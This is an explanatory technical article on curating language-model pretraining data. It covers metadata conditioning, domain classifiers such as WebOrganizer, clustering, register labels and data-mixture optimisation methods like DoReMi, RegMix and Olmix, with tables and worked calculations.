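Random codes worked as well as real names, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together. Topics also worked, but generating them took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much as training the model.

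A site address in the prompt can also change how the trained model behaves. On CommonsenseQA, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 60.9 when the prompt began with factmonster.com, the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

### Marking useful text among junk

Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suggest one reason why source names help. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because they had made up the facts, they could measure how much a model had learned:

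capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored ÷ number of parameters

A model trained on biographies stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. The researchers then changed the training text so that these useful biographies made up only an eighth of it. The rest was junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people so that the same person rarely appeared twice. The table gives the model's capacity for useful facts relative to training without junk.

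| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Relative capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 1/20 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 1/3 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Seven-eighths junk, with a marker before each useful text | 100 | 1/2 |
| Seven-eighths junk, with a marker before each useful text | 300 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths repetitive text about only 1,000 people | 100 | 1 |

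By these ratios, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits from clean text, 5 million from the mix with junk, and 50 million from the same mix with markers. The marker was an extra token with no built-in meaning. The model learned that the text after it was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph.

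The marker in this experiment separated useful text from junk perfectly. Site names cannot do this, since Ostendorff found that about half of the variation in page quality was between pages on the same host. The harm from junk also depends on its kind, as repetitive text caused no harm.

### When a label in the text fails to help

Training with labels can also make a model worse at recognising a kind of text when the labels are missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial languages. Each sequence came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. Half of the training sequences began with labels that gave some or all of these choices, and the other half began with blank labels. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a sequence,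 without labels, and checked whether the models completed it grammatically.

| Length of the beginning | Trained without labels | Trained with three of the five labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 symbols | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 symbols | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 symbols | 83% | 86% | 82% |

Training with labels seems to give a model less practice at working out the grammar from a few symbols. When given more symbols, the models trained with three labels did slightly better than those trained without labels.

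The same pattern appeared with real text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, putting the full web address before 90% of the documents. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average score over nine tests was 47.8, compared with 46.7 for training without addresses. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. They could not reproduce the Princeton team's gain from a separate cooldown, and they think differences in training text, models or testing software may explain this.

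Replacing the address with one of Wettig's 576 combinations of topic and format did not improve results. A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), compared broad and detailed versions of several labels.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in a language model's own words | 47.3 |
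| Quality score as a whole number | 46.6 |
| Quality score to one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Site's name only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9 |
| Full address | 47.7 |

A set of labels small enough for a person to balance therefore seems too coarse to speed up training when the model receives the labels directly. The gains from detailed labels are also small, at 0.2 to 1.0 points, though the researchers averaged three runs for each setting that beat plain training.

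Broad labels are still useful for steering. In the earlier study, a model trained with topic and format labels rose from 46.7 to 47.5 when the test prompts included a suitable label. Fan and colleagues also strengthened a label's effect by adjusting the score that the model gives each possible next token:

adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The label has no effect when γ is 0, its normal effect when γ is 1, and a stronger effect at higher values. They used 1.5. With the label "home and hobbies, tutorial", a sentence about tomato blight would be more likely to continue as gardening instructions.

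### Clustering by content

Clustering needs neither addresses nor categories. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, used it to split C4 into groups and trained a separate model, called an expert, on each one. They represented each document by its words, using a weighting called tf-idf. In its basic form, a word's weight is

weight = times the word appears in the document × log(documents in the corpus ÷ documents that contain the word)

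Suppose that a sample has 384,000 documents and that "blight" appears in 96 of them. Each use of "blight" then has a weight of ln 4,000, or 8.3. A word that appears in every document has a weight of zero. The researchers compressed the weights into 100 numbers per document and applied k-means clustering, which works as follows:

1. Choose a number of cluster centres, each a point in the same space as the documents.
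2. Assign each document to a centre, keeping the clusters equal in size.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its documents.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the centres settle.

A sample of 384,000 documents was enough to set the cluster centres. Each remaining document was then assigned to the cluster with the nearest centre, without the limit on cluster size.

The combined system predicts each next token by taking a weighted average of the experts' predictions, with more weight on experts whose centres are closer to the current passage. An expert whose centre is at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d² ÷ T), and the researchers set T to 0.1. With two experts at distances of 0.2 and 0.5, the weights would be 0.89 and 0.11.

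Experts trained on clusters of documents did better than a single model trained on everything, but experts trained on random groups did worse. With 168 billion training tokens, 16 clusters worked best. Using only the four nearest experts at a time, which had 5.2 billion parameters in total, the system matched the perplexity of a single 6.7-billion-parameter model that had needed 3.5 times as much computing. The equal-size rule made little difference with 8 clusters but helped with 32, because without it many clusters were very small.

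Clusters do not always match the categories that people use. Gururangan's team also clustered academic papers and compared the result with each paper's field of study. Most political science papers landed in one cluster, while physics and computer science papers were spread over several. On part of the Pile, expert models trained on clusters did slightly better than those trained on the Pile's named sources, so human categories are not necessarily the best way to divide a corpus for training.

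Developers now usually compute the embeddings with a neural network instead of counting words. Wettig and colleagues embedded their 200-billion-token sample this way and divided it into 24 clusters to compare with their 24 topics and 24 formats. The clusters were more even in size than the topics or the formats, but they had no names, so a person or a model would have to read samples to learn what each contains.

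### How far clusters, topics and formats overlap

To compare two ways of sorting the same pages, Wettig and colleagues used normalized mutual information. It measures how much knowing a page's label in one system helps in guessing its label in the other. The calculation starts with entropy, which measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the page. For a set of labels A,

H(A) = −(sum over every label a of p(a) · log p(a))

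where p(a) is the share of pages with label a. The mutual information of two sets of labels, A and B, is

I(A; B) = sum over every pair of p(a, b) · log[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) · p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the share of pages with both labels. If the labels are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) · p(b), so every logarithm is zero. Dividing by the average entropy puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

NMI = 2 · I(A; B) ÷ (H(A) + H(B))

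Suppose 100 pages are split evenly between gardening and software, and also evenly between tutorials and forum threads. With 25 pages of each combination, the NMI between topic and format is 0. If 40 of the 50 gardening pages are tutorials and 40 of the 50 software pages are forum threads, it is 0.28.

The last column of this table converts Wettig's results to an imaginary case in which each label divides the data into two equal groups. It gives the chance of correctly guessing one label from the other, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

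| Labels compared | NMI | Correct guesses in the two-group case |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters and topics | 0.46 | 88% |
| Clusters and formats | 0.13 | 71% |
| Topics and formats | 0.10 | 68% |

The clusters therefore match a page's subject much better than its kind of writing. This is unsurprising, since an article on tomato blight, a forum thread about it and an advert for copper spray share most of their distinctive words. A developer who has only clusters can select more text about gardening but not more tutorials. Adding clusters did not help, as using 576 changed the overlap with topics and with formats by no more than 0.03.

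Topics and formats overlap little, so labeling pages by both is useful. A few do go together, such as software documentation, which is nearly always about software development.

### A written taxonomy and a small classifier

WebOrganizer, built by Wettig and colleagues, starts from categories written by people. The researchers reviewed the web directory curlie.org, Google's advertising categories, Wikipedia's classification system and the most common sites in the corpus. They drafted a list of categories and had Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B apply it to sample pages. They then read the results and revised the definitions.

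Some revisions made the categories easier for the model to apply. Llama often had trouble distinguishing comment sections from discussion forums, so the researchers merged them. They also merged small subjects into larger ones and added rules for borderline cases. For example, health insurance belongs to finance, and lessons about food belong to food, not education.

The researchers gave Llama each page's address, up to 50,000 characters of its text and the 24 category descriptions, lettered A to X. They told it to choose the most prominent category and avoid shortcuts, such as assuming that every address containing "/blog/" leads to a personal blog. The prompt included five worked examples of difficult cases. The researchers shuffled the categories and examples for every page, because the order of options can affect a language model's choice. They also recorded the probability Llama gave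 each letter, as a measure of its certainty.

Like the makers of FineWeb-Edu, the researchers used the large model as a teacher for a much smaller classifier, here with 140 million parameters, which they trained separately for topics and formats. Each classifier first learned from 1 million pages that the much cheaper 8-billion-parameter Llama had labelled, and then from 80,000 that the large model had labelled. The training loss compares the two sets of probabilities:

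loss = −(sum over every category k of t_k · log s_k)

where t_k is the teacher's probability for category k and s_k is the classifier's. Suppose that for the gardening club's page the teacher gives 0.7 to home and hobbies and 0.3 to industrial, which includes agriculture. A classifier that gives the same probabilities has a loss of 0.61. One that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.93, although its first choice is the same. The classifier therefore learns the teacher's doubts as well as its answers.

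The researchers measured how often the classifiers agreed with the large model on pages that neither had trained on. "Worst category" is the lowest accuracy for any single topic or format.

| Version | Topics, average | Topics, worst category | Formats, average | Formats, worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifiers | 93.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 80.5% |
| Trained in one stage | 91.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% | 74.1% |
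| Without the page's address | 92.1% | 86.0% | 88.9% | 80.2% |

Training in two stages helped the weakest categories most. The address was more useful for formats than for topics.

These figures cover only the pages that the large model labeled with at least 75% confidence, which were 86% of pages for topics and 79% for formats. If, for illustration, the classifiers matched its labels on half of the remaining pages, their overall accuracy would be about 87% for topics and 83% for formats.

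Other teams have used the same method for narrower subjects. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a classifier with 15 medical categories, built for a medical model. Its developers trained it on 1 million pages labelled by a mid-sized model and then on 490,000 labelled by a larger one. They had first selected health pages with Nvidia's ready-made classifier, which covers 26 domains in several languages. They gave that classifier only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it could miss pages whose medical content comes later. WebOrganizer's classifiers can take up to 8,192 tokens.

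### Bias from the teacher

WebOrganizer's accuracy figures, like FineWeb-Edu's F1 score, are calculated as if the teacher's labels were correct. When the researchers shuffled the categories and examples differently, the teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned the same topic to 98% of the pages it had labeled confidently and the same format to 97%. Random errors like these have little effect on each domain's overall share, but consistent errors do affect it, and this test cannot detect them.

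Some of WebOrganizer's definitions leave a lot to the teacher's judgement. A "knowledge article" must come from a moderated platform or a reputable source, and the teacher has to judge whether a source is reputable from the text and the address. An organisation's description of itself goes in a separate category, even if it reads much the same. If the teacher labelled well-known American institutions as reputable more readily than similar ones elsewhere, the classifier would probably do the same across the corpus. Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of categories can hide important differences and introduce bias, and do not present theirs as the only valid choice.

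Developers can train a domain classifier without a teacher model by using sources with a clear subject, as in Polish ModernBERT. But the classifier may learn the style of those sources along with their subject, and then misclassify ordinary web pages on the same subject.

### Labels that Common Crawl publishes

The Common Crawl Foundation still leaves classification to its users, but now publishes some labels they can start from. Common Crawl's *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) describes a set based on GneissWeb, a filtered dataset from IBM. IBM had released a Bloom filter that recognises documents meeting its quality standard, along with classifiers for subjects including medicine, education, technology and science. The Foundation used these tools to label its pages and published the results for each URL and each host. A user can, for example, find the hosts where more than half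 of the high-quality pages are medical.

These labels save developers from downloading and classifying pages they don't want. But the subjects are few and broad, and the gardening club's page might not fit any of them. Developers who use the quality labels also accept IBM's definition of quality.

In September 2026 the Foundation released embeddings of hosts, made from the links between them without using any text. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Embeddings* explains that a program assigned each host 128 numbers and adjusted them so that linked pairs of hosts scored higher than random pairs, using 50 random pairs for each link. Training took about an hour on four Nvidia H100 chips.

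Hosts in the same language ended up close together in the embeddings, because sites tend to link to others in their own language. Developers could cluster the embeddings, or label a few thousand hosts by hand and train a classifier to label the rest. It is less clear how well the embeddings separate subjects, since a gardening club may be as likely to link to its village hall as to another gardening club.

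The Foundation trained its embeddings only on hosts with at least eight links. This kept 97.3% of all links but only 52.9 million of 279.4 million hosts, so four in five hosts have no embedding. Small sites like the gardening club's would often lack one. Each embedding also describes a whole host, however varied its pages are.

### Registers and pages that fit several labels

Linguists have long studied "registers", varieties of language tied to a situation, such as a news report, a recipe or a sermon. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses nine main registers, including narrative, opinion, how-to instructions and interactive discussion, which divide into 25 narrower ones. The classifier that assigned the labels was trained on pages that people had annotated, not on labels from a large language model.

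WebOrganizer gives each page one topic and one format. The register classifier scores each register separately and assigns every label that scores at least 0.4, so a page can have several labels or none. If the gardening club's page scored 0.62 for how-to instructions, 0.45 for discussion and 0.30 for informational description, it would get the first two labels. With a threshold of 0.5 it would get only the first, and with 0.7 it would get none.

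Pages with two registers are common. In the English part of the HPLT corpus, which comes from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, Myntti and colleagues found about 70 billion tokens that the classifier had labelled as both instructions and informational description. They used a lightly cleaned version because further filtering might have removed some registers more than others. Models they trained on one register at a time scored very differently on benchmarks, which suggests that the labels capture real differences.

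Several labels describe a mixed page better than one, but they make proportions harder to set because the shares can add up to more than 100%. A developer who wants 20% instructions and 10% discussion has to decide which target the gardening club's page counts towards. Wettig and colleagues suggest allowing several labels in future versions of WebOrganizer.

People also find these pages hard to sort. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) reports that annotators often disagree about the register of web pages, and that some linguists prefer continuous scales to separate classes. When annotators disagree, some apparent classifier errors come from ambiguity in the page. A classifier's scores can therefore be more informative than its final labels. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that HPLT's makers published the scores so that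 users could set their own threshold.

### Languages other than English

WebOrganizer's classifiers are built on an English embedding model, so they are not suitable for most of the world's languages. Register classifiers transfer better across languages. *Beyond the English Web* found that a model pretrained on many languages, then trained to classify English pages, could also label pages in Finnish, French and Swedish. HPLT's developers used a classifier that covers 16 languages to label pages in up to 100. The labels can't be checked directly in languages without annotated pages, and they are probably less reliable for languages unlike those 16.

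Hand-labelled collections for such checks are small. *Babbar26 main x genre* (2026) presents one with about 1,100 pages in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. It sorts the pages into only five kinds of writing, compared with WebOrganizer's 24 formats, and measures how consistently annotators applied the five labels.

A common shortcut is to label web text with a classifier built for another kind of text. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes corpora in South Slavic languages, such as Slovenian and Croatian, with 17 topic labels from a classifier designed for news. The classifier's accuracy has been measured only on news articles, so its performance on shops, forums and personal sites is unknown. The corpus builders also inspected the largest sites in each corpus by hand, which they describe as crucial for quality.

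Using the same categories in every language makes corpora easier to compare. For this reason, *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) applies WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats to Romanian text. It also adds six levels of education, from preschool to postgraduate. But categories based on English directories can hide subjects that matter more elsewhere. For example, a Romanian page about a village saint's day could be labeled as religion, social life or travel.

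*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) combines clustering with a taxonomy to reduce this problem. It clusters multilingual embeddings separately for each pairing of language and region, so the topics come from local text. It then matches each cluster to one of 14 categories in an existing taxonomy of culture, which makes the regions comparable. The clusters keep local detail that the 14 categories lose, but using that detail requires reading samples in each language to learn what the clusters contain.

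## Choosing how much of each domain to use

Once a corpus has domain labels, a developer has to choose a mixture, meaning the share of training text to take from each domain. The only sure test of a mixture is to train the full-size model on it. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, along with two short follow-up stages, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, according to *Olmo 3*. Few developers could afford a second run just to compare two mixtures. DeepMind's seven mixture trials for Gopher covered only four sources. With 24 topics, there are about 960 billion ways to divide the text in steps of 5%.

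Developers therefore test mixtures on small proxy models, which take little compute to train, and use the best mixture for the large model. DoReMi and RegMix are two well-known methods for this.

### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, adjust the mixture while a single proxy model trains, giving more weight to the domains where the model has most left to learn. To allow for text that is hard for any model, the researchers first train a reference model of the same size on a default mixture and compare the two:

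excess loss on a domain = proxy model's loss − reference model's loss

At each training step, the program multiplies every domain's weight by e raised to its excess loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two domains each have a weight of 0.5, with excess losses of 0.30 and 0.10. Multiplying gives 0.675 and 0.553, which rescale to 0.55 and 0.45. The weights also determine how strongly each domain's text changes the proxy model, so training concentrates on the domain where the model does worst. The final mixture is the average of the weights over all steps.

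DoReMi used proxy and reference models with 280 million parameters to choose a mixture of the Pile's 22 parts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it. The two small runs took 8% as much computing as the large one. The chosen mixture raised the share of filtered Common Crawl text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The 11% is lower than the 18% given earlier because it counts tokens, not bytes.

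Even so, the large model predicted all 22 parts, including arXiv, better than a model trained on the default mixture. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, while training on text in between also improves its predictions in other domains. The large model's average accuracy on five tests was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

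A larger proxy model, with 1 billion parameters, produced a worse mixture. It increased the share of pages linked on Reddit the most, rather than the share of Common Crawl, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture improved less. The researchers suspect that their method of adjusting weights works less well in larger models.

DoReMi needs no benchmark, so the mixture is not tuned to particular tests. However, it treats every domain as equally worth predicting, so a developer who cares more about science than about adverts cannot directly express that preference.

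### RegMix

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, replace the single long proxy run with many short ones:

1. Draw several hundred random mixtures and train a small proxy model on each.
2. Measure every proxy model on a target, such as its loss on a benchmark.
3. Fit a regression, a formula or program that predicts the target from the shares.
4. Predict the target for a very large number of new mixtures, and average the best 100.

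Predicting the results of a million mixtures takes less than ten seconds of processor time. Most of the cost is in the first step, and even that is small. The researchers trained 512 models, each with 1 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens each. Compared with training one model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, that takes

(512 × 1 million × 1 billion) ÷ (1 billion × 25 billion) ≈ 2%

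as much computing. The proxy models can also train at the same time, while DoReMi's steps have to follow one another. RegMix did as well as DoReMi or better with a tenth of the computing.

*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats RegMix as what statisticians call a mixture experiment, in which the ingredients' shares must add up to 100%. Raising one domain's share always lowers others, so no trial can isolate the effect of one domain.

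Wettig and colleagues adapted RegMix to the 200-billion-token sample they had labelled with 24 topics and 24 formats. They ran it separately for topics, formats and clusters, each time training 512 proxy models of 50 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each. Training one set of 512 took about 360 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as training one of the larger models they later used to test the mixtures.

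The random mixtures start from the square root of each domain's share of the corpus, and the shares are then varied at random around these values. Entertainment pages have 7.4 times as many tokens as adult pages in the corpus, but taking the square root reduces this ratio to 2.7, so more of the trials test small domains.

The researchers targeted MMLU and HellaSwag. Models this small often score at chance level on multiple-choice questions, so they measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte. They fitted a regression made of many small decision trees for each test and averaged the two predictions. On 50 held-out mixtures, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was about 0.9 for topics, formats and clusters.

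### How far a domain can grow

A mixture is useful only if the corpus has enough text to fill it. If a domain has a share q of the corpus and a share p of the training text, then training without repetition requires

p × training tokens ≤ q × corpus tokens

so the domain can grow by a factor of at most

p ÷ q ≤ corpus tokens ÷ training tokens

Wettig's test models each trained on about 29 billion tokens from the 200-billion-token sample, so a domain's share of the training data could be at most 200 ÷ 29 = 6.9 times its share of the sample. The researchers selected 30 billion tokens per model to allow for losses in processing, and limited the search to mixtures in which no domain's share was more than 6.5 times its share of the sample.

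Science and technology came close to the limit. It makes up 4.1% of the sample, or 8.2 billion tokens, and the best mixture for MMLU raised its share to 26.3%, or 7.9 billion of the 30 billion training tokens. That share might well have been larger if the limit had been higher.

The limit tightens as training runs get longer. The web part of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, has about 8 trillion tokens, and the training mix uses about 4.5 trillion tokens of web text. If training repeats no pages, a domain's share of the web text can grow to at most about 1.8 times its original size. Four passes through a domain would raise the limit to about 7 times. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) uses four passes as its standard limit. The original version of RegMix let any domain grow up to 15 times, however long the training run, as *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) notes.

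### Different tests, different mixtures

The table shows some of the shares that the search chose for MMLU, for HellaSwag and for the average of the two, in percent.

| Domain | Corpus | For MMLU | For HellaSwag | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 10.9 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
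| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |

Some of HellaSwag's questions come from the how-to site wikiHow, which probably explains the large share of tutorials. Optimizing the mix for HellaSwag also more than doubled the share of adult pages, from 1.1% to 2.7%. Few developers would want this, and it shows the risk of choosing the mix by benchmark score alone.

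Using topics and formats together gives 576 combinations, and finding shares for all of them at once would need many more proxy models. Wettig and colleagues instead multiplied the two mixtures:

share of (topic, format) = share of topic × share of format

Suppose the gardening club's page is labelled as a home and hobbies tutorial. That combination would get 10.9% × 20.3% = 2.2% of the training text, or about 660 million tokens. If topic and format were unrelated in the corpus, only 5.9% × 3.6% of its 200 billion tokens, or about 420 million, would be in that combination. When a combination has too few tokens, the researchers take every page in it, which here would include the club's page, and increase the other shares to fill the gap.

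### What mixing did to the models

The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each selection of pages and tested it on nine benchmarks. They chose all of the mixtures in this table to do well on both MMLU and HellaSwag.

| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the corpus | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Mixture of clusters | 31.8 | 59.4 | 53.2 |
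| Mixture of topics | 31.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Mixture of formats | 31.7 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| Mixture of topics and formats | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier with topics and formats | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| DCLM's classifier | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| DCLM's classifier with topics and formats | 33.8 | 63.1 | 56.1 |

Mixing topics and formats raised the average by 3.0 points, slightly more than FineWeb-Edu's classifier did, without scoring any page for quality. Much of this gain came from tests the search had not targeted, such as ARC-Easy, which rose from 62.2 to 69.7. Tuning to a single test was riskier, since a topic mixture tuned to HellaSwag alone raised that score to 60.1 but lowered the nine-test average to 51.2, below that of the random pages.

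To combine mixing with a quality classifier, the researchers used the mixture to decide how many tokens to take from each domain, then filled each quota with the highest-scoring pages. This makes the classifier stricter in some domains than in others. When domains are defined by topic alone, the mixture for both tests would use about 93% of the science pages, so the classifier could reject only the lowest-scoring few. When they are defined by format alone, it would use about 7% of the product pages, so the classifier would reject most of them.

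Adding the mixture to FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the average by 2.0 points but left the MMLU score unchanged. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where the classifier alone had done worse than random selection. Adding the mixture to DCLM's classifier raised the average by 1.0 point.

Small differences in the table are uncertain. The researchers left out a tenth test, BoolQ, because its results were unreliable. The model trained on random pages scored 63.8 on it, and the one trained on DCLM's selection scored 54.4. Including BoolQ would have reduced DCLM's lead over random pages from 3.5 points to 2.2.

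### Quality filters as hidden mixers

A quality classifier also changes the mixture, because some domains have more high-scoring pages than others. Developers who use one often don't know what mixture they end up with. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8% and of knowledge articles from 3.6% to 15.2%, and it cut entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. DCLM's classifier kept more comment sections, creative writing and pages about games.

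To measure how much of each classifier's benefit comes from the mixture of domains it selects, Wettig and colleagues copied that mixture but chose the pages within each domain at random. If the classifier helped only by changing the mixture, the copy would do as well as the original. The table gives the average score on nine tests and, in brackets, the share of the classifier's gain over random pages that the copy recovered.

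| Training text | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic shares | 52.4 (29%) | 51.8 (9%) |
| Same format shares | 52.5 (33%) | 52.0 (16%) |
| Same shares of topics and formats together | 53.8 (84%) | 52.8 (35%) |
| The classifier's own selection | 54.2 | 55.1 |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore seems to help mostly by favouring certain kinds of page, while DCLM's depends more on which pages it picks within each kind. The percentages are rough because the gains are small. The total gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier is 2.6 points, so an error of half a point in the copy's score would move the 84% by about 19 percentage points.

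Despite the 84% figure, developers still have reason to keep the classifier as well as the mixture. On MMLU, copying the shares recovered 73% of the gain. With the mixture fixed at the one tuned for both tests, choosing pages with FineWeb-Edu's classifier instead of at random still raised the average from 54.6 to 56.2.

Filtering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web pages, a problem that mixing mostly avoided. Perplexity on those pages was 12.1 for the model trained on random pages, 14.7 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection, and 12.9 for the one trained on a mix with the same shares of topics and formats as that selection.

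### Dolma 3 and Marin's Datakit

Recent open corpora combine domain labels with quality scores. Olmo 3 sorts Dolma 3's web pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics and divides each topic into 20 quality levels, giving 480 groups. It chooses text from the corpus using "token-constrained mixing", which accounts for how much text each domain has, and "quality-aware upsampling", which repeats better pages more often.

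In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues describe the mixing method in detail and test it on DCLM's pages, sorted into the 24 topics, using proxy models with 30 million parameters. They found that the number of proxy models needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, and they recommend at least 3 × (domains + 1). For 24 topics the minimum is 75, compared with the 512 in Wettig's experiments. Giving each of the 480 groups its own weight would require at least 1,443.

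They predict a proxy model's bits per byte on each of 52 tests with the formula

predicted bits per byte = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m domains, and the regression fits c and the a's separately for each test. A negative a means that more text from that domain lowers the loss. The program then looks for the mixture with the lowest average over all the tests.

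Larger models did better when trained on mixtures closer to the corpus's own domain shares than on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The researchers found these mixtures by adding a penalty for moving away from the corpus's shares. The regression makes errors, and a search for the lowest prediction tends to find mixtures whose loss the regression underestimates.

Developers keep adding and removing datasets, and each change would normally require a new set of proxy models. Chen's team avoids most of this work by keeping the relative proportions of unchanged domains fixed. Suppose a web corpus is 25% science, 25% health and 50% everything else, and its developers want to add a collection of code. They can treat the web text as one block and search only for its share against code. If the search gives 80% web text and 20% code, the final mixture is 20% science, 20% health, 40% other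 web text and 20% code.

The researchers tested this method over five successive changes, ending with 64 domains. The method needed 216 proxy models, compared with 832 for a full new search, and kept 95% of the full search's improvement. With a variant that recalculated a few more of the shares, a 1-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 training steps to match what the unadjusted mixture achieved in 61,000.

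*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, the pipeline of the open Marin project. Datakit starts from 152 open datasets, many of them based on Common Crawl, with 25.25 trillion tokens in total. Removing duplicates cuts 2.13 trillion tokens, and removing text that contains benchmark answers cuts another 14 billion, which leaves about 23.1 trillion.

Datakit sorts this text into 40 topics using embeddings, without a written list of categories. A separate model scores each document's quality and places it in one of five bands, with different cut-offs for prose, code and mathematics. These cut-offs keep the quality score from favouring a content type just because its documents usually score higher. Each of the resulting 200 groups gets its own sampling weight, which the Marin team chose by training just over 1,000 proxy models and fitting a regression to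 their benchmark results. By Chen's rule, 200 groups would need at least 603 proxy models.

Nvidia's *CLIMB* also searches for how much of each embedding cluster to use, but in several rounds. A 950-million-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture did 2.0% better on average over 12 tests than Meta's slightly larger Llama 3.2 1B. Differences in the models' design and training could explain some of the gap.

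### Whether small models predict large ones

All of these methods assume that mixtures keep the same ranking as models and training runs grow. *Data Mixture Optimization* describes the strong assumptions behind extrapolating to larger scales as brittle, and the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) warns that proxy models inevitably introduce some bias.

There is fairly good evidence that small models can predict which mixtures will work best for larger ones. In the original RegMix experiments, a regression fitted to the smallest models, reported as having 1 million parameters, ranked 64 mixtures for 1-billion-parameter models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of small and large models on the same mixtures and found a correlation of only 0.73 when the small models had 1 million parameters, but above 0.89 when they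 had 15 million or more. They also checked RegMix's published code and found that its "1-million-parameter" models were closer to 15 million, which would explain the difference.

The length of the training run causes more trouble, because it changes how often scarce text repeats. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, gives them 20% of the mixture and plans to train on 10 billion tokens. The full run will go through the articles 20 times. A trial one-sixteenth as long goes through them only 1.25 times, so it shows the benefit of good text without the harm of repeating it too often.

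Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repetition Mismatch* with mixtures of FineWeb and either Wikipedia articles or medical abstracts. In a trial one-sixteenth as long as the full run, the best share of FineWeb for a 1.17-billion-parameter model was 85 percentage points away from the best share in the full run. When they also shrank both sources to a sixteenth of their size, so that the Wikipedia articles repeated as often as in the full run, the gap fell to 10 points.

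The correction did not always help. For models with 30 million parameters, it made the single short trial 20 to 30 points less accurate. Extrapolating from trials of several lengths also worked without the correction, but those trials took 19% to 94% of the full run's tokens. Wettig's limit on growth avoids the problem for web text, since no page repeats in either the trials or the test models. The problem returns when developers allow four passes over the data or add small collections.

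A third weakness is that RegMix and Olmix draw their trial mixtures at random around the corpus's domain proportions, so with hundreds of small domains nearly all the trials look alike. Baniecki and colleagues split Wettig's sample into 288 combinations of topic and format and trained 1,024 proxy models on mixtures drawn this way. Even the best regression predicted the ranking poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.39.

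Their alternative, LinMix, makes the trials as different as possible. For each proxy model, it puts the domains in random order and adds each one up to its limit until the mixture is complete, so nearly every domain is either at its maximum or absent. It then fits a linear regression, which gives each domain one number for how much it helps, and fills the final mixture with the most helpful domains first.

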